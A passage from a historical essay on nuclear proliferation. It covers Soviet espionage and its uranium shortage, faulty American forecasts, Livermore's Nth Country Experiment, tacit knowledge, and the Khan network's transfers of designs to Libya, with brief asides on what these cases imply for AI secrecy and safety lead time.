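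American spending shows the same imbalance between information and material. By Ord's breakdown, Los Alamos accounted for 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's costs, while Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the enriched uranium and plutonium, accounted for 80 per cent. Ord warns that money understates the difficulty of scientific insight, since talented physicists were scarce but not especially expensive. Still, Hall and Fuchs had stolen the results of one of the cheapest parts of the project, and Stalin had to pay for the rest.

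He also needed people who could understand what the spies sent. When Kurchatov first saw the MAUD report in late 1942, he recognised it as the work of very good physicists and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought. A country without a strong school of nuclear physics could not have made that judgement.

### American forecasts of the first Soviet test

American experts knew about the uranium shortage, and it misled them. The forecasts below appear in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, by Steury (2005), a member of the CIA's history staff. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

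| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | 1952 to 1955, at a normal peacetime pace |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | possibly 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves | probably 1960 to 1965, if the Soviet Union worked in complete secrecy |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | about 1951 |
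| October 1946 | US intelligence | 1950 to 1953 |
| December 1947 | CIA | doubtful before 1953 |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | by January 1951 |
| July 1948 | CIA | most probably mid-1953 |

A few guesses were too early. Senator Arthur Vandenberg wrote in December 1945 that Russia might need only two years to build a bomb. But the CIA's forecasts got worse as its analysts did more work. Their July 1948 memorandum, in the Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, calls a bomb by mid-1950 only "remotely possible". It also says that in the summer of 1947 the lack of progress had seriously disturbed the highest Soviet authority. This fits Holloway's account of the missed deadline, so the analysts knew of real Soviet delays but overestimated how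 long they would last.

An American weather aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the explosion on 3 September 1949, during a flight from Japan to Alaska. On 20 September, while scientists were already examining the samples, the CIA office that wrote the estimates repeated that mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the Soviet test three days later. The agency's director told Congress that the error was only "a few months", which is roughly true counting from the earliest date his analysts had allowed, but their most probable date was almost four years too late.

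Steury blames a general failure to piece the evidence together more than any single mistake. The analysts based their estimates of Soviet uranium on pre-war geological surveys and thought export controls were working. They discounted much better evidence. From early 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. This was at least six times as much as the United States produced in a year, and so much calcium of that purity could only be for making uranium metal. The analysts calculated that such a programme would need more uranium than they believed the Soviet Union had in reserve, but they did not revise their estimate.

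They also based their timetable on the American project, although the Soviet Union knew from the start that a bomb would work. They gave no weight to espionage. In July 1950, after Fuchs's arrest, the CIA still held that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from its spies in the Manhattan Project.

Gordin notes that people with more secret information tended to make later, and therefore worse, forecasts. Groves knew that his agents controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, but most of the physicists did not. He was right that limited uranium and industry, and the needs of a ruined economy, would slow the Soviet Union down. But he did not foresee how far Stalin would go to overcome these limits, forcing the whole economy to serve the project and seizing factories from Central and Eastern Europe. The physicists' forecasts were closer partly because they paid less attention to real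 obstacles.

This result complicates the case for denying trailing actors a scarce material. The uranium shortage did delay the Soviet bomb, but American officials overestimated the delay, partly because they trusted their own count of the world's uranium.

### Ord's lesson for AI

Ord uses the leaks to criticise a plan for AI safety in which developers would first make AI more powerful, then work on safety and control just before it reached general intelligence. He argues that even a group with security as tight as Los Alamos's would leak its key ideas between two months and two years after each breakthrough. Its rivals would then be just behind, leaving it almost no lead time for safety work. So that work has to proceed alongside AI development.

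The history of the Soviet bomb has good examples of how hard secrets are to keep. In 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that the United States was working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists had disappeared from the journals. Later, American officials removed a sentence about a reactor problem from the second release of the Smyth Report. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and realized from the deletion that the problem was important.

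Still, Ord is generalising from one very successful spy service. As he acknowledges, the Soviet Union had unusually many recruits who believed in communism, and it was allied with the United States at the time. German and Japanese spies seem to have achieved little. He suspects that a commitment to openness in technology could motivate leakers today, which is plausible but hard to test.

A larger problem is that his figure measures how long an idea takes to leak, and a rival must still build something with it. If l is the time until the idea leaks and b is the time the rival then needs to use it, the trailing actor's lag is

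L = l + b.

For the plutonium bomb, the time needed to learn the design (l) was close to zero, since Hall had described the weapon before anyone tested it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the United States did, and nearly all of that lag was the time needed to build it (b). Similarly, Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, although its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew many of the secrets legitimately.

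The hydrogen bomb fits Ord's conclusion better, though not his explanation. Fuchs passed on early American ideas for it in 1948, but Soviet leaders did not order a full programme until Truman publicly announced the American one. Holloway believes that the design they tested successfully in November 1955 was the Soviet scientists' own. That month the scientists told the Soviet leadership they did not know whether the Americans had thought of the same principle. The test came three years after the American Mike test, so the Soviet Union caught up faster with its own hydrogen bomb design than it had with a stolen fission design. By 1955 it had the reactors, the uranium and experienced weapons scientists, so perfect secrecy would not have given the United States much more time.

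How well the argument carries over to AI therefore depends on b. A rival with as much computing power as the leader could use a leaked training method within months, and Ord's figure would then be close to the whole lag. A rival without advanced chips would face something more like the Soviet uranium shortage, unless it stole a finished model's weights and so did not have to train its own. In either case, Ord's practical advice still holds if making AI safe takes longer than L, and nobody knows that it would take less than four years.

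Tighter secrecy could also make safety harder to achieve. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It discusses Ord's argument alongside Zaidi and Dafoe's, which is that secrecy can damage an organisation's ability to deliberate and undermine the trust rivals need to cooperate. A leader that locked down its research to gain a few more months might then find it harder to agree with its rivals on how to use that time.

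## The Nth Country Experiment: can newcomers design a bomb from public sources?

Soviet scientists copied a stolen design because it was the quickest way to a working bomb. By the 1960s so much nuclear physics was in print that American officials wondered whether the next country would need spies. After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, analysts worried more about how many countries would eventually have the bomb than about which would be next, and called this the Nth country problem. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

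A year later the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, one of the two laboratories that designed American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to test how hard the design work was. It asked a few young physicists to design a bomb from unclassified sources.

### The rules of the experiment

The laboratory wanted to know whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design, as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The yield had to be "militarily significant". The rules gave no number for this, but under them a few such weapons should be enough to have a significant effect on a small nation's foreign relations. This standard was fixed, because the bomb had to change how other countries treated its owner, however far it fell short of the American weapons of 1964.

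Most public information about the project comes from records posted by the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research institute that obtains and publishes declassified documents. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in physics, started work in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the project's report, placed all three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, though headlines sometimes call them students. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested they could not.

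The physicists could read any unclassified publication and use the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid classified information. They and the committee monitoring them communicated only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer by looking surprised. If they wanted to run a test, they described it on paper. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), an intermediary then took the request to anonymous bomb designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. The physicists needed security clearances for their own work, because American law made any weapon design secret as soon as it was created.

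The participants had two advantages over the Manhattan Project's scientists. They knew a bomb could work, which General Groves had called the biggest secret of all in 1945. They could also draw on two decades of open publications, many of which existed because of Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for spreading civilian nuclear technology. The leading countries' progress since 1945 had therefore made a first bomb easier for a newcomer to design.

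The experiment took three years instead of the one the laboratory had planned. Dobson and his colleagues had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. A "hypothetical test" followed in April 1967. They had chosen the harder of the two types of bomb that the United States used in 1945, partly because they found it a more appealing problem, and they admitted they could have finished the other much sooner. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, observed that a real government might care more about quick results.

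### The verdict and the missing evidence

Dobson and Selden spent the following months presenting their work to officials at Los Alamos, the CIA, the State Department and elsewhere, in the style of a television news programme. Nobody told them whether the design was any good until after their last briefing at Livermore. Frank then said that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

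*No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003), a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article based on interviews with the participants, made the story widely known. The magazine's summary was that three postdocs with no nuclear knowledge could design a working atom bomb. That may be true, but the public can't check it, because the Energy Department released only part of the laboratory's summary report in 1995. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, points out that the department withheld the specific conclusions about whether the design was practicable. It also withheld most of the design and the whole list of publications the physicists had read.

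The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, read what remained after the deletions and found no sign that anyone except the postdocs expected the bomb to work as they predicted. Eby and Germain's critique, also full of deletions, reported that the laboratory's calculations, made with computer programs the postdocs did not have, differed from two of the postdocs' numbers. The reviewers thought that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". Wellerstein was unimpressed by Frank's remark, a decades-old recollection that gave no figure. He guessed that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most, "if anything", and concluded that it was unwarranted to cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design.

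The documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 answer part of this. One is a heavily censored report on the briefings, in which Frank stated that the experiment had succeeded. Its success and its use of only unclassified sources were the only facts about it that were not secret. In another document, a State Department official who had attended a briefing told colleagues that the physicists had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". He was presumably repeating what the laboratory had told him, so this is hardly independent confirmation, but it does show that the postdocs were not alone in believing that their design would work. The laboratory's calculated yield remains secret, and the Archive has appealed against the deletions.

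Frank's verdict and the reviewers' critique may both be correct, since a design can be good enough to explode even if its designers have no sound basis for predicting its yield. For a fixed danger threshold, the size of the yield matters less than whether the bomb works at all. By the two-thirds rule, a 3-kiloton bomb would do the same blast damage as the Hiroshima bomb over about a third of the area, and Wellerstein notes that even less than one kiloton, in the right place, could cause enough death and destruction for a terrorist's purposes. The design might not have worked at all, but a government could find that out with a test if it had enough material to spare and was willing to let other countries know.

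### Tacit knowledge and the possibility of forgetting the bomb

Wellerstein adds that a design on paper is far from being a weapon. A country would still have to produce the fissile material, make the parts and assemble them without killing its own staff. The Livermore physicists produced a design detailed enough for a machine shop to work from, but no shop had to build it. Their colleagues' calculations also replaced at least some of the tests that a real newcomer would have had to carry out and interpret itself.

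The experiment left out much of the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, thought most important. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully pass on in documents. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not write instructions that would teach anyone else. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that designing and building nuclear weapons depends on such skill, so if the experienced designers died without training successors, the weapons would in an important though qualified sense have been uninvented. A later generation would still have the textbooks but would have to repeat much of the original process of invention. Even a ban on nuclear tests might cause some of this loss.

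*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* restated the argument for newspaper readers, using the history of the first weapons. The physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The article also cited the slow progress of the Soviet Union and Britain in copying the American bomb, although the Soviet Union had Fuchs's documents and Britain had scientists with experience of Los Alamos.

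That slowness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Soviet Union would have spent most of the time getting uranium and plutonium even if Fuchs had been able to pass on skills as well as documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge the massive effort that went into producing plutonium, but we can't tell from a project's length how much of the delay came from missing skills and how much from missing material.

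Livermore's early history is a cleaner test. Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, that the laboratory's designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down when they began work in 1952. Their first two tests still failed, and one explosion was so weak that it left its test tower standing. Fissile material was not the problem. But the laboratory was testing unfamiliar designs and materials, and a country copying a twenty-year-old type of bomb would be attempting something easier.

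Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme without stopping it. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes one such delay in Iran's enrichment programme. Iranian technicians had the parts and instructions for their centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but a significant number of the machines destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually traced the failures to a small mistake in how workers handled the parts. Carrigan thinks finding it probably took them weeks. Once they had found the mistake, it was easy to put into words, so at least some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has noticed that it needs writing down.

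### How both sides can be right

MacKenzie and Spinardi's best evidence concerns the most advanced designers. Those they interviewed at Los Alamos and Livermore insisted that computer programs of up to a million lines could not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the United States had enough experience to exercise that judgement. Dennis estimates that even an excellent astrophysicist would need about ten years of training. Dobson and Selden had nothing like this experience when they produced their design, and they did not need it to aim for the yields of 1945.

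The two men considered their fission design credible without a test, perhaps too confidently, but wrote that they could see "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". A lack of tacit knowledge was a much greater obstacle at the frontier than at the fixed level of capability that would make a new nuclear state dangerous.

The two sides disagreed less than their headline claims suggest. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, and thought that South Africa had to some extent done so. Frank told his audiences that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts about fission weapons, and that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer. He evidently saw no conflict between this and the success of his experiment.

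Uninvention looks doubtful for first-generation bombs. If a few good physicists could produce a plausible design from public sources in three years, their successors could do it again as long as the books survived. The skills that would fade are those needed for work at the frontier. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) presents a more defensible version of the idea, in which the erosion of tacit knowledge is one part of dismantling a whole weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions.

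Countries can also acquire the skills lawfully. Carrigan finds that successful nuclear programmes almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. They sent their own scientists abroad instead, often to civilian laboratories. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne, a US national laboratory, and at least one of them later led the country's Atomic Energy Board. After 1991, Western governments feared that large numbers of unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would move to hostile states. This did not happen, although Dennis cites reports that one such scientist later helped Iran.

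Equipment can also replace skill. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that at first worked only for the one technician in each laboratory who had "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine that does it. A similar dispute has started over AI and biological weapons. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments are falsely reassuring when they treat tacit knowledge as a barrier, because language models can put into words much of what a determined person needs to know. Its examples include a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The nuclear record suggests a middle position, in which missing skills delay a newcomer by an amount that is hard to predict and shrinks over time.

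### Material as the remaining barrier

The experiment's own figures show that design was a small part of the cost of a bomb. An appendix to the report called plutonium production the major expense of the weapon. It estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. The whole design took three person-years of work, less than the staff of those plants would do in a week.

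As with the Soviet bomb, the earliest possible date is max(d, m), the later of the dates for design and material. A country that started both jobs at once, with physicists as good as Livermore's, could expect a design in about three years. It would be lucky to have its plutonium by then, since even the Manhattan Project had needed about that long. A faster design would then not have produced a bomb any sooner. Tacit knowledge still matters, but much of it concerns producing the material and so affects m. Iraq bought key equipment abroad and had still not solved the problems of producing fissile material when it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

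A country would need people like Dobson and Selden to design a bomb, so Nautilus goes too far in saying that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could do it. But many countries had a few such people by the 1960s. These countries' main obstacle to a first-generation bomb was by then fissile material rather than design knowledge, however far ahead the American designers were. Fissile material was expensive to make until better technology lowered the cost.

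The 15 or 20 nuclear powers Kennedy warned of never emerged. Since the experiment began, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons and kept them, and South Africa built some and gave them up. Secrecy about the basic design did very little to limit the spread. Scarcity of fissile material explains only part of it, because several countries that could have produced the material chose not to build a weapon.

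## China, Pakistan and Libya: an early design reaches the black market

Governments that had the bomb sometimes helped others get it, so a newcomer did not always have to steal a design or work one out from library books. One chain of transfers began in Moscow in 1957, passed through China and Pakistan, and ended in Libya in 2003. At each step, the supplier provided something older than its best.

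### Soviet help to China

Chinese leaders wanted a bomb from early on, but the Soviet Union at first offered them only civilian nuclear technology. On 15 October 1957 it signed an agreement to help China build a complete nuclear weapons industry. It promised a "teaching model" of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and the uranium compound needed to start enrichment.

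*Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) uses Chinese and Russian archives to trace how much of this China received. The Soviet Union had tested a true hydrogen bomb in 1955, but the scientists it sent to China could lecture only on a fission bomb designed in 1951. Soviet leaders turned down a proposal to share anything more advanced. The R-2 missiles they supplied had already been retired by the Soviet army. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal who ran the Chinese programme, complained that the Soviets wanted to stay well ahead and so gave China outdated equipment to copy.

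Nie was probably right about the motive. Holding back the newer weapons protected the Soviet Union's relative advantage but did nothing to keep China from becoming a nuclear power, since a 1951 bomb was enough for that.

Relations soured in the summer of 1958, when China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival government on Taiwan, without consulting its Soviet ally. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, began to fear that Mao Zedong would drag him into a war with the United States. Relations worsened when the Chinese took months to hand over an American air-to-air missile that had landed in China without exploding, and a crucial part of its guidance system was missing. Soviet officials then found reasons to delay the model bomb, asking first for a special storeroom and then for better security. According to one Russian account, the model sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about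 half a year because nobody gave the order to send it.

Soviet leaders finally withdrew the offer in the *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee*, dated 20 June 1959. They explained that Western governments might learn of the transfer and use it to wreck talks on a nuclear test ban. They added that China would need at least two years to produce fissile material and would have no use for the design until then.

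In terms of max(d, m), the refusal was a weak measure because the Soviets were delaying the design when the material was going to come later. The letter even proposed that Soviet experts keep helping China produce fissile material, which was the harder part of the job.

The real setback came a year later, when the Soviet Union recalled all its nuclear specialists, including five who were installing equipment at the Lanzhou enrichment plant. The recall was complete by 23 August 1960, when only nine of the 30 industrial projects the Soviet Union had promised to help with were finished. Chinese engineers often had to start over. When Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, had announced an independent effort in July 1959, he had allowed eight years for it, but China tested its first bomb after little more than five, on 16 October 1964. The project's code name, 596, stood for the year and month of the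 Soviet refusal. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called the refusal a blunder because it came too late to stop the Chinese and left the Soviet Union with no leverage over them.

The 1964 bomb had a yield of 22 kilotons, about the same as the Nagasaki bomb. China Daily's *This Day, That Year* (2019) records that China tested a hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967, two years and eight months after the 1964 test. The same step had taken the United States seven years and the Soviet Union six.

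### What China gave Pakistan

China and Pakistan had been close since the 1960s because both were hostile to India. After India's first nuclear test, in 1974, Pakistan decided to build its own bomb, and American officials soon suspected that China was helping.

American officials had trouble proving that China had helped Pakistan develop nuclear weapons. CIA records published in Burr (2013), *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates*, show that the agency had no hard evidence at the end of 1979. By January 1983, an American intelligence estimate reported that China had agreed orally in 1974 to help Pakistan develop a "nuclear blast" capability and had made a hedged commitment in 1976 to provide weapons technology. The estimate also said China might already have given Pakistan a fairly complete package of information on a proven design.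 In a June 1983 paper posted by the National Security Archive (2004), the State Department was confident that China had helped with fissile material but less sure that it had helped with the design.

When American diplomats asked in 1982 whether China was helping Pakistan develop nuclear weapons, Chinese officials would not give a clear answer. In January 1984 Premier Zhao Ziyang declared at a White House dinner that China did not help other countries to develop nuclear weapons. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Bombs from Beijing*, Chinese scientists were still working in Pakistan's secret enrichment plant a few months later.

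The most detailed account of China's help to Pakistan comes from Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who led Pakistan's work on enrichment. Smith and Warrick reported it in 2009 in *Pakistan’s Khan confirms China’s help with nukes*. Khan wrote that in 1982 a Pakistani military aircraft left Urumqi, in western China, with five steel boxes holding enough weapon-grade uranium for two bombs. The uranium came with a blueprint for a simple weapon that China had already tested. He traced the deal to a 1976 meeting between Mao and Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto.

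In return, China got help with enrichment. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) recounts how Khan went to Beijing for Mao's funeral in September 1976 and briefed Chinese nuclear officials on enrichment technology he had stolen in the Netherlands. China's enrichment programme was lagging, and Pakistanis later helped build a plant for it at Hanzhong.

Khan is an imperfect witness. The Deccan Herald notes that he wrote his account for Pakistani intelligence after his detention in 2004 for unauthorised nuclear trade, and he said that China gave the uranium at his personal request. American officials told Smith and Warrick that they had known about the uranium for decades, which supports him, but the evidence for the transfer is still only testimony. The evidence that China supplied a design is much stronger, because papers with Chinese text later turned up in Libya.

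If Khan's story is true, Pakistan had a tested design and the material for two bombs in 1982. Burr, citing Feroz Khan's history of the Pakistani programme, writes that it barely had one weapon in 1987 and had none that a fighter aircraft could really deliver until 1995. The formula max(d, m) gives only the earliest possible date. If a is the time a country needs to turn a design and material into a working weapon, the actual date is

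max(d, m) + a.

By Khan's dates, a was about five years for Pakistan. (The government may also have kept the Chinese uranium in reserve, in which case a was shorter.) American analysts seem to have allowed much less time. In July 1982 they thought Pakistan could accumulate five to ten uranium weapons by the end of 1986, which proved too early. They had previously expected the Soviet bomb much later than it came.

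### Why states help others get the bomb

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2010) asks in *Exporting the Bomb* why states give nuclear weapons technology to other governments, despite the risk that the recipient might one day use it against the giver. One of his examples is France, which gave Israel sensitive nuclear help from 1959 to 1965. Israel had probably built its first weapon by 1967.

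Kroenig found that states share nuclear technology for strategic reasons. A state is more likely to help if the new bomb will constrain one of its enemies. It is less likely to help if it is much more powerful than the recipient, because it would lose some of its ability to use conventional force there, as Good Authority's *Why do states share nuclear secrets* explains. States that depend on a superpower's goodwill are also less likely to help. Many analysts had assumed that states in economic trouble sold the technology for hard currency and ignored the risk, according to the Belfer Center's *Exporting the Bomb*, a summary of Kroenig's book.

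France's help to Israel fits this pattern. Egypt, under Gamal Abdel Nasser, was arming and supporting the rebels France was fighting in Algeria, and led the Arab states against Israel. A nuclear-armed Israel would constrain Egypt without threatening France. The Kennedy administration tried to persuade Israel not to build the bomb, but France had tested its own in 1960 and did not need to give way to American pressure. China's help to Pakistan also fits, with India as the shared enemy.

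Kroenig's theory makes sense only if nuclear weapons have an absolute danger threshold. A powerful country loses freedom of action when a weaker one gets the bomb, even if that bomb is decades behind its own. This gives the strongest states the most reason to oppose proliferation, and leaves much of the supplying to second-tier states such as France. At the end of 1968, three years after France had stopped helping Israel, the CIA thought France had still not produced a deliverable hydrogen bomb. An agreement that covered only the most advanced arsenals would not have covered France or, later, Pakistan.

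The Soviet promise to China fits Kroenig's logic less well. The Soviet Union was the second most powerful state in the world and shared a long border with China. An earlier historian, Victor Gobarev, attributed the decision to Khrushchev's romantic belief in world revolution. Shen and Xia think he was repaying a political favour. In June 1957 he had narrowly defeated rivals in his own party, and he wanted the support of foreign communists. Mao gave it at once, and by 22 July the Soviet government had told the Chinese that it was willing to help with new weapons. The timing makes this explanation persuasive, but it does not rule out a strategic motive, since the two countries also had a common enemy in the United States. The Soviet withdrawal of help seems to fit Kroenig's logic much better. By 1959 Khrushchev's position at home was secure, and he had come to see a nuclear-armed China as a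 danger to his own country.

Money may also have played some part. The 1983 American estimate found that China was selling nuclear materials abroad partly to earn foreign currency, though it treated Pakistan as a possible special case because of the alliance. Even in Pakistan's case, China received centrifuge technology that it badly wanted. A theory about governments also explains little about a supplier who was working at least partly for himself.

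### Khan's network and its exposure

In the 1970s Khan had worked for URENCO, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. He took its designs for gas centrifuges, which made enrichment cheaper and easier to hide, and used them to build up Pakistan's programme. Crail reports in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that the model Khan later sold to Libya and Iran was his own version of a URENCO machine. North Korea was the third known customer.

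The business worked through middlemen. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the International Atomic Energy Agency's final account of Libya's programme, describes how they ordered parts from firms in different countries and shipped them on to the buyer. It lists thirteen countries, including Germany, Japan, Malaysia, South Africa, Switzerland and Turkey. Most of the thirteen had no nuclear weapons, and some had little or no nuclear industry.

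Not every country that was offered help accepted it. Iran Watch's *Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990* reports that papers found in Iraq suggest Khan offered the country help with a weapon design that year. It also cites a press report that Iraq and Syria both turned down the services of Pakistani scientists.

The network collapsed in 2003, when American and British intelligence exposed it and a shipment of its equipment was found on the way to Libya. On 19 December Libya announced that it had been working on undeclared nuclear technology and would give it up. In February 2004 Khan confessed on television to passing nuclear secrets to North Korea, Libya and Iran, as CBS News' *China Nuke Traffic Link* reported. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, then pardoned him.

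### The bomb documents from Libya

Libya also handed over a set of weapon drawings and instructions, packed in two white plastic bags from a tailor's shop in Islamabad. *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China* (Warrick and Slevin, 2004) draws on interviews with officials and experts who had studied the documents. The main ones were in English, some others contained Chinese text, and many were copies of copies. Someone had added published articles from American weapons laboratories.

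The bomb resembled one that China had tested in the 1960s. It was smaller and more sophisticated than the American bombs of 1945, but one expert called the designs "very, very old". Handwritten notes from lectures by Chinese weapons experts in the early 1980s accompanied the designs. Arms Control Wonk's *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Design That Ended Up in Libya* quotes the researchers David Albright and Corey Hinderstein, who thought the note-takers worked for Khan, because they had added rude remarks about a rival Pakistani programme.

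The Mail & Guardian's *Following the paper trail of a nuclear warhead* (2004) reported that Pakistan had apparently never used this design and that the weapon it tested in 1998 was more modern. So the design Libya got around the end of 2001 was some 35 years old and outdated even by the standards of the country that supplied it.

Libya may not have set out to buy this design. If it did, that would be direct evidence for a fixed threshold. One official guessed that the network had included the papers free with an order for enrichment equipment, as "the cherry on the sundae". Libyan scientists told inspectors that they had not seriously studied the papers, and they did not know that a few essential parts were missing. Other investigators suspected that the sellers were holding those parts back until Libya paid more, which would mean that the design was not free.

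Libya's other purchases are better evidence of what it wanted. It spent years and a great deal of money on centrifuges descended from a 1970s European design, which were meant to produce fissile material. Libya later confirmed that it was seeking nuclear weapons. These purchases would not have brought it any closer to matching the American arsenal.

The experts regarded the sale of weapon designs as the network's most serious act. Albright, a former UN weapons inspector, said that this design would be highly useful to Iran and North Korea, whose missiles could carry it. Libya had no missile that could. The threshold for a state that wants to put its bomb on a missile is therefore somewhat higher than the technology of 1945, since the weapon has to be small enough to fit. A terrorist group could make do with less, and one European expert remarked that it could drive such a bomb away in a pickup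 truck. There is no public proof that Iran or North Korea ever received the drawings.

### The Tinner files

Investigators could secure the papers from Libya, but other copies existed. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including information on weapon design, was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on. Arab News quoted the agency's finding that network members had access to a substantial amount of information about making a nuclear weapon.

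The best-known files belonged to Friedrich Tinner and his sons Marco and Urs, Swiss engineers who had worked for Khan's network. Swiss investigators found bomb designs among their computer files. The Swiss government had the material destroyed and announced this in May 2008. Some of the designs were reportedly for a smaller and more advanced weapon than the one in the Libyan papers.

The Tinner files suggest that the network had a newer design to offer as well as old ones, though nobody has shown publicly that a customer bought it. The files also show how little control anyone had over designs by then. Destroying one set of files was sensible, but other copies may have existed.

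### Why Libya failed

Libya spent more than twenty years on its programme and never enriched any uranium. The IAEA pieced together the main events from Libyan statements, the equipment and interviews with members of the network.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1978–1981 | Libya imports 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger |
| January 1984 | Khan offers centrifuge technology; Libyan officials decline it as too demanding |
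| 1986 | Libya buys a plant for processing uranium from a Japanese company, partly assembles it and never runs it |
| 1989–1991 | Libya buys information on an older type of centrifuge from Khan and decides that it has overpaid |
| 1992 | A foreign expert leaves after about ten years without producing a working centrifuge |
| 1997 | The network delivers 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more |
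| October 2000 | Libya completes its first successful test of a single centrifuge |
| From September 2000 | Libya orders 5,000 centrifuges of a newer type, and later raises the order to 10,000 |
| Late 2001 or early 2002 | The bomb documents arrive |
| April 2002 | Libya moves its older centrifuges for security reasons, before finishing any of the groups it was installing |
| From December 2002 | Parts for the newer centrifuges arrive in large numbers, but none of the rotating parts |
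| December 2003 | Libya gives up the programme |

Some of these entries depend on Libya's own account. Libya first told inspectors that it had turned to Khan in 1995, and admitted to the earlier dealings only after members of the network contradicted it.

Libya had money, willing suppliers and uranium, which had been the main Soviet problem in 1945, but it lacked competent people. In a February 1985 report, later published by Burr, the CIA cited poor leadership, a lack of coherent planning and too few trained staff, and judged Libya highly unlikely to have a nuclear weapons capability within ten years. That forecast held for the whole life of the programme. When inspectors arrived, much of the equipment was not working or was still in its packing crates. The IAEA concluded that Libya could not design or manufacture the components of a weapon.

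In the notation used for Pakistan, Libya had most of *d* by early 2002 but never obtained *m*, so a complete design would have made no difference. Even the best drawings would not have shortened *a* much, because the scientists who received Libya's drawings did not notice what was missing, though the three physicists at Livermore surely would have.

China received better help because Soviet specialists taught skills that remained after they left. The Soviet Union never delivered the model bomb, it left most of the promised projects unfinished, and its specialists took blueprints with them when they went home. But they had trained a generation of Chinese engineers, and leading Chinese physicists had worked at a Soviet-led research institute at Dubna. Shen and Xia cite a former head of China's Institute of Physics, who recalled that its staff of about 60 nuclear physicists grew to 6,000 while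 the chief Soviet adviser was there, between 1957 and 1959.

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig found statistical evidence that transfers of sensitive nuclear technology are an important determinant of which states get nuclear weapons. The cases of China, Israel and Pakistan support this finding, but Libya's case shows that a transfer alone is not enough.

Libya's failure is only partly reassuring. The government chose to give up after its shipment was seized, and nobody knows what it would have achieved with another ten years and the missing parts. Libya was also about the weakest of Khan's customers. Iran, another customer, had trouble with its centrifuges too, but its engineers found out why.

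## The gas centrifuge: a fixed threshold becomes cheaper to reach

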